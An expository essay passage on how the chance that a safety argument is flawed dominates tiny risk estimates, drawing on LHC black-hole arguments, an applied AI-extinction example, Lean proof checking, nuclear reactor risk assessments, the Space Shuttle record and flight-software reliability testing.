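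If a collider did produce a neutral, stable black hole, its growth rate would depend on the distance at which gravity switches from an unfamiliar form, involving extra dimensions, to its ordinary one. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometers, the black hole would grow too slowly to matter within the life of the solar system. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometers, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, but astronomers see such stars that are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every distance.

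A disaster could happen only if the arguments from evaporation, charge, and growth all failed. As an illustration, if each has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If the failure of one instead raises the chance of failure for each of the others to 50%, the chance that all three fail is 0.25%, which is 2,500 times higher. The benefit of extra arguments therefore depends almost entirely on how much their assumptions overlap. Kent noted such an overlap between the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments about strangelets, because the cosmic-ray bounds also need theoretical assumptions.

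An error in quantum theory that prevented black holes from evaporating would probably also prevent them from losing their charge. This strengthens the safety case, because the Earth and Sun would already have stopped charged black holes. Observer selection also does not undermine the argument from white dwarfs, because people would still be alive to notice if those stars were missing.

Ellis and colleagues relied on this work when they concluded that microscopic black holes "present no conceivable danger". Four of the five, including Mangano, worked in CERN's theory division. Ellis later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion" because the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter. People so close to an experiment may share blind spots.

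Ord and colleagues asked what a reader would have to believe to accept the LHC's risk. Let L be the largest acceptable number of expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the formula requires

P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ L / 6.5 billion.

If L is 1,000, the product must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 is seriously flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and wanted more analysis than the safety report provided.

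Some of that further argument was available, because even if every reason for thinking black holes harmless failed, the LHC would still have to be able to make one, and under ordinary general relativity it can't. A physicist who doubts that extra dimensions exist could reasonably put P(X|not A) well below 0.15%. That would be a personal judgment, though, and the LHC's safe operation since 2008 provides almost no evidence for or against it.

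### Applying the formula to AI

Suppose someone produced a proof that a particular superintelligence had only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing human extinction. No such proof exists, and the inputs that follow are invented. If the proof has a 1% chance of being unsound, and the chance of extinction would be 10% in that case, then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.99) + (0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001.

The risk is one in a thousand, a million times the claimed one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the proof is unsound. Lowering the claimed figure to one in a trillion would make no practical difference, but halving the chance of an unsound proof would halve the risk.

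An estimate of 10% moves much less. Rearranging the formula shows why:

P(X) = P(X|A) + P(not A) × [P(X|not A) − P(X|A)].

The term in square brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the correction cannot exceed P(not A). When P(not A) is 1%, an estimate of 10% becomes a value between 9.9% and 10.9%. A correction of up to one percentage point can make a one-in-a-billion estimate up to ten million times larger.

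| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that the argument fails | Risk if it fails | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% | 50% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 99.9999999% | 1% | 10% | 99.1% |

Allowing for a flawed argument weakens near-certainty of doom as much as near-certainty of safety. In the last row, it raises the chance of survival from one in a billion to almost 1%. A moderate estimate barely changes when its argument has a small chance of being wrong, but that isn't evidence that the estimate is right. The arguments behind most 10% estimates are far looser than a proof, and someone who thinks they have a 50% chance of failing may end up with a very different number, as in the fourth row. The same arithmetic applies to safety cases, the structured arguments companies make that AI systems are safe.

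One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because the argument that dropping it is safe also has some chance of being wrong. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it, and the two risks cancel. This answer works for pencils, but it is less clear how plausible a mechanism for disaster must be before the risks stop canceling, and people who disagree about superintelligence often disagree about this. The formula also doesn't rule out all small probabilities. Lottery organizers can rely on odds of less than one in a million because they have a well-understood process and many past draws to support them.

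The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it, as its authors acknowledge. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. In their example, the risk would then be

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still a hundred times the reported figure. Someone has to be very confident that their argument is wrong before it can be ignored.

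The most serious objection is that P(X|not A) is itself a guess. In the same example, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of argument failure, changing P(X|not A) from one in a million to 10% raises the overall risk from two in a billion to one in 10,000. Neither value can be checked by experiment. When a safety argument fails, the reader is left with whatever they would have believed without it, since the failure is not itself evidence of danger. For strangelets, that belief can be fairly low, because a disaster requires several unlikely things to be true at once. For superintelligence, the risk without a sound safety argument is close to the quantity that experts dispute. The formula can show that a claim of one in a billion needs more support than its argument provides, but it cannot produce a validated number to replace it.

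### What proof checking removes

P(not A) is easier to study, and in October 2026 mathematicians obtained unusually direct evidence about it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Over 24 days, Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents as they rewrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step.

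The agents found many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 "noteworthy deviations from the published record" that it had to resolve. That is about one for every 440 pages of work that specialists had relied on for decades. Up to 7% of the articles had one, if each was in a different article, compared with the 0.1% to 1% that Ord and colleagues took from retractions. The comparison is rough because these articles were long and exceptionally difficult, and few of the deviations would have led to a retraction.

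The largest problem was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion used in the theorem's 1986 proof, but proved the theorem another way. Published arguments may therefore be wrong more often than retractions suggest, though their conclusions are wrong much less often than the arguments. This is some reason to think P(X|not A) is low, but mathematicians usually have several reasons to believe a theorem before anyone proves it, and there may be only one reason to believe a safety claim about a new technology.

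Proof checking almost eliminates calculation errors. The proof checker Lean can itself have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a false proof that Lean accepted, though Lean's developers fixed that bug in the next version. A greater risk is that Lean correctly checks a proof of the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it accidentally allows all the numbers to be zero.

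Experts often make such mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal that researchers translated into Lean by hand and then reviewed. AI audits later found mistakes in 11 of the translations. Seven other theorems were false as printed in the journal, mostly because a trivial assumption was missing.

A correct Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that people read. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument so that Lean accepts it. The theorem is still proved if its formal statement is right, but Lean has not checked the written argument. This would matter for a safety proof if engineers based their decisions on the written version.

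In Ord and colleagues' terms, checking a proof raises P(C) nearly to 1 but leaves P(T) and P(M|T) unchanged. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculation 99%. The argument then has a 2.1% chance of failing. Even perfect checking of the calculation would lower that only to 1.1%. The Castle Bravo yield calculation left out a reaction, and verifying every line of it in Lean would not have revealed the omission.

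Pure mathematics largely avoids this difficulty, because a group is anything that meets the definition of one. The definitions still need checking, though, and those behind Axiom's final statement run to about 5,600 lines. In a November post on Xena, the author reported not having met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded, since a mistake in the list of groups would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

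A proof that an AI system is safe would need formal definitions of the system, the people and machines around it, and the outcomes that count as catastrophic. Completing the proof would not show that these definitions were right, because leaving out a way for the system to cause harm would make the theorem easier to prove.

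## Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle: estimates later tested by accidents

Engineers and officials estimated the probability of disaster for nuclear reactors and for the Space Shuttle, NASA's reusable spacecraft, before any disaster had happened. Accidents later tested these estimates, which has never happened with the collider bounds.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and if cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and can release radioactive material. Engineers call serious overheating of the fuel "core damage" and state its frequency per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year.

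The earliest estimates were little more than guesses. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of a severe accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. General Electric calculated the same figure in 1966, according to Raju's *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014). The company reasoned that a catastrophe required three major subsystems to fail and that each would fail once in a hundred years, so it multiplied 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 to get one in a million. Probabilistic risk assessment also calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of component failures, but much more carefully.

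### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it.

Take an invented plant whose emergency cooling has one valve and two pumps, either of which can do the job alone. The system fails if the valve sticks shut or if both pumps fail. Suppose the valve sticks once in 100,000 demands and each pump fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the fault tree gives

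P(emergency cooling fails) ≈ 0.00001 + (0.001 × 0.001) = 0.000011.

This number goes into the event tree. Suppose the plant loses normal cooling once every ten years, and when emergency cooling also fails, the operators find another source of water nine times out of ten.

| Emergency cooling | Operators' backup | Result | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core safe | Once in 10 years |
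| Fails | Works | Core safe | Once in 1 million years |
| Fails | Fails | Core damage | Once in 9 million years |

The method is attractive because it needs no record of core damage. Pumps and valves fail often enough that engineers can count the failures and use those counts in fault and event trees to estimate the probability of an accident nobody has seen.

But the multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose that in one demand out of 10,000, a flood has filled the room that houses both. The chance of losing both pumps is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the one in a million that multiplication gave, and core damage becomes ten times as frequent. Engineers call this common-cause failure. A standard way to allow for it is to assume that some share β of each pump's failures, which have total probability p, will disable the other pump too:

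P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If β is 10% and p is 0.001, the result is again about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from βp. A third pump would shrink the term for independent failures but would not reduce βp if the same flood can reach all three. Analysts need records of joint failures to estimate β, and these are much scarcer than records of single failures.

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 of them. Raju points out that if each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) notes that reactor models generally treat the event that starts an accident as independent of the state of the safety systems. At Fukushima, the same earthquake cut off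 the plant's outside power and caused the tsunami that disabled the backup generators.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full risk assessment of this kind was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of $4 million. They traced thousands of possible accident paths and put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. They gave the uncertainty in their accident probabilities as a factor of five either way, which would place the core-melt figure between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. For 100 reactors, they put the chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 or more people soon afterwards at one in a million per year, and noted that a meteor was equally likely to kill that many in a US city.

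At the time, American reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which was far too little to check the estimate. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, twenty times the study's figure, there would have been an 82% chance of no meltdowns in that period.

The study's weakest point was that it might have missed some accident sequences. It conceded that there was "no way of proving that all possible accident sequences" had been considered, but argued that such a systematic search was unlikely to have missed anything important. The year it was published, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through control cables and disabled cooling systems that were supposed to back each other up. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report by staff of the US regulator,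 says that the study analyzed the implications of that fire only cursorily. Detailed models of fires were developed later.

Critics in Congress and elsewhere attacked the study, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group called trees combined with adequate data the best available tool for estimating accident probabilities. But it found that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated", because the data were often thin, some of the statistics were questionable, and the study had been unable to quantify common-cause failures. The group could not tell whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low. It most harshly criticized the executive summary, which most readers relied on and whose "soothing tones", a phrase quoted in the NRC's own history, hid the uncertainty.

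In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. The industry's researchers disagreed in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which argued that the study's estimates were probably too high and, at worst, too low by less than a factor of four.

Ten weeks after the NRC's announcement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency supply. According to Siu and colleagues, the study had argued, against the prevailing view, that small leaks could matter more than the huge pipe breaks regulators worried about, and that human error was a major source of risk. But it left out the possibility that poor control-room instruments could lead operators to deprive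 the core of water. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) identifies that omission as the main reason the accident lay outside the study's estimate.

Three Mile Island was much clearer evidence of a gap in the study's model than of an error in its total estimate. By the time Siu and colleagues wrote, American light-water reactors, the water-cooled kind that the study covered, had run for about 3,840 reactor-years with no other core-damage accident. At the study's estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in that time is about 17%, so this record alone is not enough to reject the estimate.

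### The worldwide record after Fukushima

The world's reactors together have run for much longer. If accidents strike independently at a rate of λ per reactor-year, the probability of n accidents in T reactor-years is

P(n) = (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n!.

After Fukushima several researchers divided the number of accidents by the number of reactor-years. Their answers depended heavily on what they counted.

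| Reactors pooled | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, including some experimental reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 reactor-years | Siu and colleagues |
| All commercial, Fukushima counted as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 reactor-years | Raju |
| All commercial, Fukushima counted as one | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 reactor-years | Raju |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima only | 3 | About 15,000 | 5,000 reactor-years | Benjamin and colleagues |
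| Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 630 reactor-years | Siu and colleagues |
| US light-water reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 3,840 reactor-years | Siu and colleagues |

Raju's longer list adds an accident at Greifswald in East Germany and two at Saint-Laurent in France, where small amounts of fuel melted. He counts the three Fukushima reactors separately because each contributes its own operating years to the total. That is reasonable for estimating an average rate, but the formula above assumes that accidents are independent, and one tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns.

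At a rate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number in 15,000 reactor-years is 0.75. The chance of three or more is about 4%, and the chance of six or more is about 1 in 7,000. The *Reactor Safety Study* covered only the two types of reactor then common in the United States, and the reactors at Chernobyl and Saint-Laurent were of quite different types, so the second figure is less decisive evidence against the study than it seems.

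Raju challenged newer claims. Areva and Westinghouse, which hoped to sell reactors to India, estimated core damage rates of about 7 and 5 in 10 million reactor-years, respectively, and officials gave a rate of one in 10 million for a Russian design. If every reactor in the world had been as safe as the Russian design was claimed to be, the expected number of accidents by the end of 2012 would have been 0.0015. Raju concluded that the accident record rules out such rates with near-certainty, even if safety had improved exponentially.

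The main dispute is over whether to pool data from different reactors. Siu and colleagues object that a worldwide average treats all reactors as "exchangeable", as if they had the same design and operating conditions. In the United States, estimates for individual plants range from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and many plants have changed a great deal since Three Mile Island. The vendors' reactors were new designs with almost no operating history, so accidents at older reactors cannot directly refute the vendors' figures.

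The objection is sound, but if no two plants are alike, a figure of one in 20,000 for a particular plant could be checked only by running that plant for many thousands of years. Siu and colleagues accept that accidents this rare cannot validate the models, and write that risk assessments "do not make predictions". A regulator can use the figures for a single plant without treating them as predictions. But adding up the figures for a fleet gives an expected number of accidents, and a large enough excess over that number would count against them.

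The case against pooling would be stronger with evidence that safety has improved, but studies conflict on whether it has. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), which covers 174 nuclear incidents and accidents of all sizes, found that their rate dropped significantly after Chernobyl. Rose and Sweeting looked only at core melts and found little or no learning, but there have been so few melts that a real improvement would be hard to detect. A more recent count, Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, lists ten core-damage events in more than 19,000 reactor-years to the end of 2021, or about one per 1,900, even when Fukushima is counted as a single event.

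Risk estimates for similar reactors can also differ by a factor of about ten. Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, compared 11 Japanese reactors with 26 American ones of the same generation and broadly similar design. The estimates, which exclude earthquakes, tsunamis and floods, averaged about 2.5 in a million per reactor-year in Japan and 24 in a million in the United States. One major safety addition since Fukushima would only halve the Japanese figure. Narukawa and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to modeling practice, including lower assumed failure rates for some components, and warn against treating a low estimate as a direct measure of safety. The tenfold difference is larger than the factor of five that the *Reactor Safety Study* allowed in either direction.

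### The Space Shuttle

NASA had used mathematical risk analysis in the Apollo program but dropped it because the results were unacceptably pessimistic, according to *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*. NASA designed the Shuttle without such analysis, trusting good engineering to make it safe. The Shuttle first flew in 1981. On January 28, 1986, on the program's 25th flight, *Challenger* broke apart after launch and its crew of seven died.

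The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

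Earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets provided a simple reference class. The official responsible for public safety at launches had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might reduce the rate to below 1 in 100 but not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two such rockets, which roughly doubled the chance of a rocket failure on each flight. NASA officials replied that the earlier flights had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

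The spread of opinion about the main engines was even odder. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and their managers at 1 in 100,000. An outside consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. The highest estimate was at least 1,000 times the lowest.

The 24 safe flights before *Challenger* were nearly certain if the risk per flight was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, but they also had a 79% chance if it was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated. They therefore favored the managers' estimate by only 1.27 to 1. With the loss of *Challenger* included, the record favored the engineers' estimate by nearly 800 to 1. The Shuttle flew 135 times in all, and NASA lost a second orbiter, *Columbia*, on February 1, 2003. If the risk was the same on every flight, two losses in 135 flights favor 1 in 100 over 1 in 100,000 by about 260,000 to 1.

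Before NASA lost *Challenger*, it had evidence that hot gas was eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists sealing problems on 14 of the 24 flights before the accident. On one of them, the erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman answered that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the design has failed, and nobody can say how far the next crack will go. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued for hours that it was too cold for the seals to work. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) describes how their managers overruled them under pressure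 from NASA.

Near the end of the program, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's latest risk model to earlier flights, adjusting it for the design at each stage. The estimated risk was 1 in 12 on the first flight and about 1 in 10 when *Challenger* was lost. The engineers' estimates had been much closer to these figures than the managers' estimates, but they were probably too optimistic as well.

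This reconstruction is also an estimate, made by people who knew which parts had failed. At a risk between 1 in 12 and 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was about 8% to 12%. Either NASA was lucky or the model's risk estimate is somewhat too high for those flights.

Better analysis in the 1980s would have improved the estimate but still left it far too low. When Benjamin and colleagues removed from the reconstruction what engineers learned from the two accidents, they found that a detailed assessment just before *Challenger* would have put the risk at roughly 1 in 50, about a fifth of its true value. Most of the missed risk came from the booster seals and from foam that broke off the fuel tank during launch. Such foam later destroyed *Columbia* by puncturing its wing.

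Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that new rockets fail more often than risk assessments predict because the models usually describe a mature vehicle, after early flights have exposed its faults. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the initial risk of the Soviet Soyuz family was about ten times the risk engineers could have known about, and that of the American Atlas about three times. The Delta rocket, whose designers had started from the older Thor and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, had almost no such gap. For reactors, Benjamin and colleagues put the true risk in 1975 at 4 to 10 times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure. These multipliers could roughly correct estimates for new machines, but they range from about 1 to 10 even among familiar kinds of system.

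### What the method does well

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment value the totals less than what engineers learn while calculating them. The *Reactor Safety Study* drew attention to small leaks, operator mistakes and common-cause failures years before regulators would otherwise have studied them closely. Later assessments showed that a complete loss of electrical power was among the most important dangers at many plants, and owners made changes as a result.

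Comparisons between two versions of a plant are also more reliable than the figure for either. Let K be the risk that the model includes and U the risk that it omits. If a new pump lowers the included risk from K₁ to K₂, the true improvement is

(K₁ + U) − (K₂ + U) = K₁ − K₂,

and the omitted risk cancels. The NRC uses such differences when plant owners ask to change their equipment or procedures. The cancellation fails if the change affects U as well, for example if the new pump sits in a room that nobody realized could flood.

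Rankings of accident paths can be wrong for a related reason. A ranking omits any path that analysts left out of the model and places too low any path they underrated, as happened with foam strikes before *Columbia*. Someone who uses the ranking to decide where to spend money may then spend none of it on the most serious problem.

The models improve as plants run. After Browns Ferry, analysts added detailed fire scenarios, and a French study in 1990 led them to include accidents during shutdown, when people had assumed that reactors were fairly safe. Siu and colleagues report that when the NRC compared the predicted reliability of five types of safety system with operating records, four matched reasonably well, and the fifth had too few data to tell. Early experts had overestimated how often accidents would begin. Operating records therefore support the method's estimates for pumps, generators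 and cooling systems. Estimates of core damage also depend on a complete list of accident paths, and those records cannot confirm that the list is complete.

### How the errors came to light

Engineers could correct their estimates because they had records for components such as emergency generators and could replace a guessed failure rate with a measured one. Models that multiply the probabilities of the steps to an AI catastrophe use the same arithmetic, but most of those steps have no such records.

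Having many reactors also helped test the estimates. One reactor could have run for its whole life without providing much evidence about a risk of one in 20,000, but hundreds of them had several accidents within a few decades. But the disagreement over pooling their data has continued since 2011 because the reactors differ.

Finally, the accidents left people alive to investigate them. Investigators could dismantle the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island, recover wreckage from both Shuttles and question the people who had made the decisions. They could not have learned much of what they did without the accidents. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell during its first 25 flights, because nobody had addressed the main causes. According to Benjamin and colleagues, redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40%. It rose by about 80% in the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using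 Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris began to hit the spacecraft. After *Columbia* it fell by about 35%. By STS-133, one of the last flights, the risk was down to 1 in 90, according to Orr (2015), still more than a thousand times the figure managers had believed before *Challenger*.

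## Flight software: how much failure-free testing can show

Aircraft regulators have to judge a new airliner before passengers board it, so they cannot wait for accidents to correct their estimates the way NASA did with the Shuttle. Their best-known requirement is that a critical system should fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this number from the overall objective that aircraft systems cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

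Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They thought the requirement reasonable because each aircraft would probably have many other critical systems. But official guidance exempted software faults from the requirement, and the industry's software standard explained that no available method could estimate their probability with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected to the exemption and asked what it would take to demonstrate such a low failure rate for software.

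Software fails because of mistakes in its design, not because it wears out, and a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever the same circumstances recur. Its failures are still a matter of probability because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will trigger a mistake or when they will arrive. Engineers can build a bridge to carry far more than its expected load, but software has no obvious equivalent of a heavier load. A program that handles extreme inputs correctly can still fail on an ordinary combination of inputs.

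### Three billion hours

Suppose a program runs through n independent trials without failing, and let p be its chance of failure on each trial. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If each hour of operation is a trial, a bound of one in a billion requires about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Running 100 copies at once would reduce this to 3,400 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

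Testing works well for less strict targets. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in an emergency. The original target was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, but a review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Engineers later tested the software extensively and confirmed the weaker claim with high confidence. About 4,600 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is at most one in 1,000.

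Flight software cannot be tested so easily. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and the first failure among 10,000 copies tested at once would still take 114 years.

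One shortcut Butler and Finelli examined was to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, instead of testing the final version from scratch. They tried this with data from six experimental programs. On the trend fitted to one of them, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

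Simulation can speed up testing for a system that acts rarely. If the system receives one input a day and a computer can simulate each in a tenth of a second, the tests would take 1.3 years. But flight-control programs handle ten or more inputs every second, so there are few idle periods to skip. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge in their 2011 retrospective, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, that faster, cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is accurate and the program that checks the outputs is correct.

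Another shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the aircraft follow the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Reactor analysts went wrong by multiplying probabilities in this way for backup pumps and generators. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult.

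Tests cannot establish independence at the required level either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, there would be about three joint failures in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were instead one in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures, and anyone who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

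### An even chance of another t hours

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by working with credences. A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, the weight that a person gives to each possible failure rate before seeing the evidence. They assumed that the program fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, and tried to represent ignorance with a flat prior, which gives equal weight to equal ranges of λ. After t₀ hours without a failure, the weight on each value of λ becomes t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving a further t hours is then

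∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without a failure. Its chance of running for another billion hours without a failure is about one in a million.

The flat prior is very pessimistic. It gives a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as much weight as a rate between zero and one, and Littlewood and Strigini admitted that it was "rather unrealistic". They therefore asked what prior would justify a favorable conclusion. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of failure-free testing, that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. The assessor would have had to give it a 45.8% chance before the tests began, so the tests would have raised the estimate by about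 four percentage points.

Some engineers took these results as a reason to stop assigning probabilities to design faults. Others used them to defend existing practice, arguing that regulators could not demand an impossible demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both responses. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what can be shown, because the limit depends on the system and the other evidence about it.

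### Taking the worst prior

Few assessors could defend a complete prior, which needs a weight for every possible failure rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced a method, now called conservative Bayesian inference, that requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs supported by the evidence. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic answer to the question at hand.

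Suppose an engineer has studied a program's design and is 99% confident that it has no dangerous faults and will never fail, but has no view about how often it would fail if it did have such faults. Before any tests, the worst case is that a faulty program fails on every demand. The expected probability of failure on each demand is then 0.01 × 1, or one in 100.

One successful demand rules out that possibility. Let z be the failure probability of a faulty program. After n demands without a failure, the expected probability of failure on the next demand is

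0.01 × z(1 − z)ⁿ / [0.99 + 0.01 × (1 − z)ⁿ].

The method uses the z that makes the expected failure probability as large as possible. If z were large, the program would almost certainly have failed during the tests, and if z were tiny, the next demand would carry little risk. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the worst value of z is about one in 1,000, which gives an expected failure probability of 3.7 in a million, about 2,700 times lower than before the tests.

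The answer still depends heavily on the engineer's initial confidence:

| Initial confidence that the program never fails | Expected failure probability before tests | After 1,000 demands without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 280 in a million |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 39 in a million |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 3.7 in a million |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 in a million |

In the worked example, testing raises confidence that the program is free of faults only from 99% to 99.6%, and by less if the remaining faults are rarer than one in 1,000. The engineer must base the initial 99% on other evidence, such as the quality of the design or the developer's past work.

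A developer would need a very long record of success to justify high confidence in its next program. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past projects. If nothing else is known about the method's success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 99% would take 98 flawless projects. Someone would also have to show that each of those 98 programs was flawless, which is the same problem as showing it for the new one.

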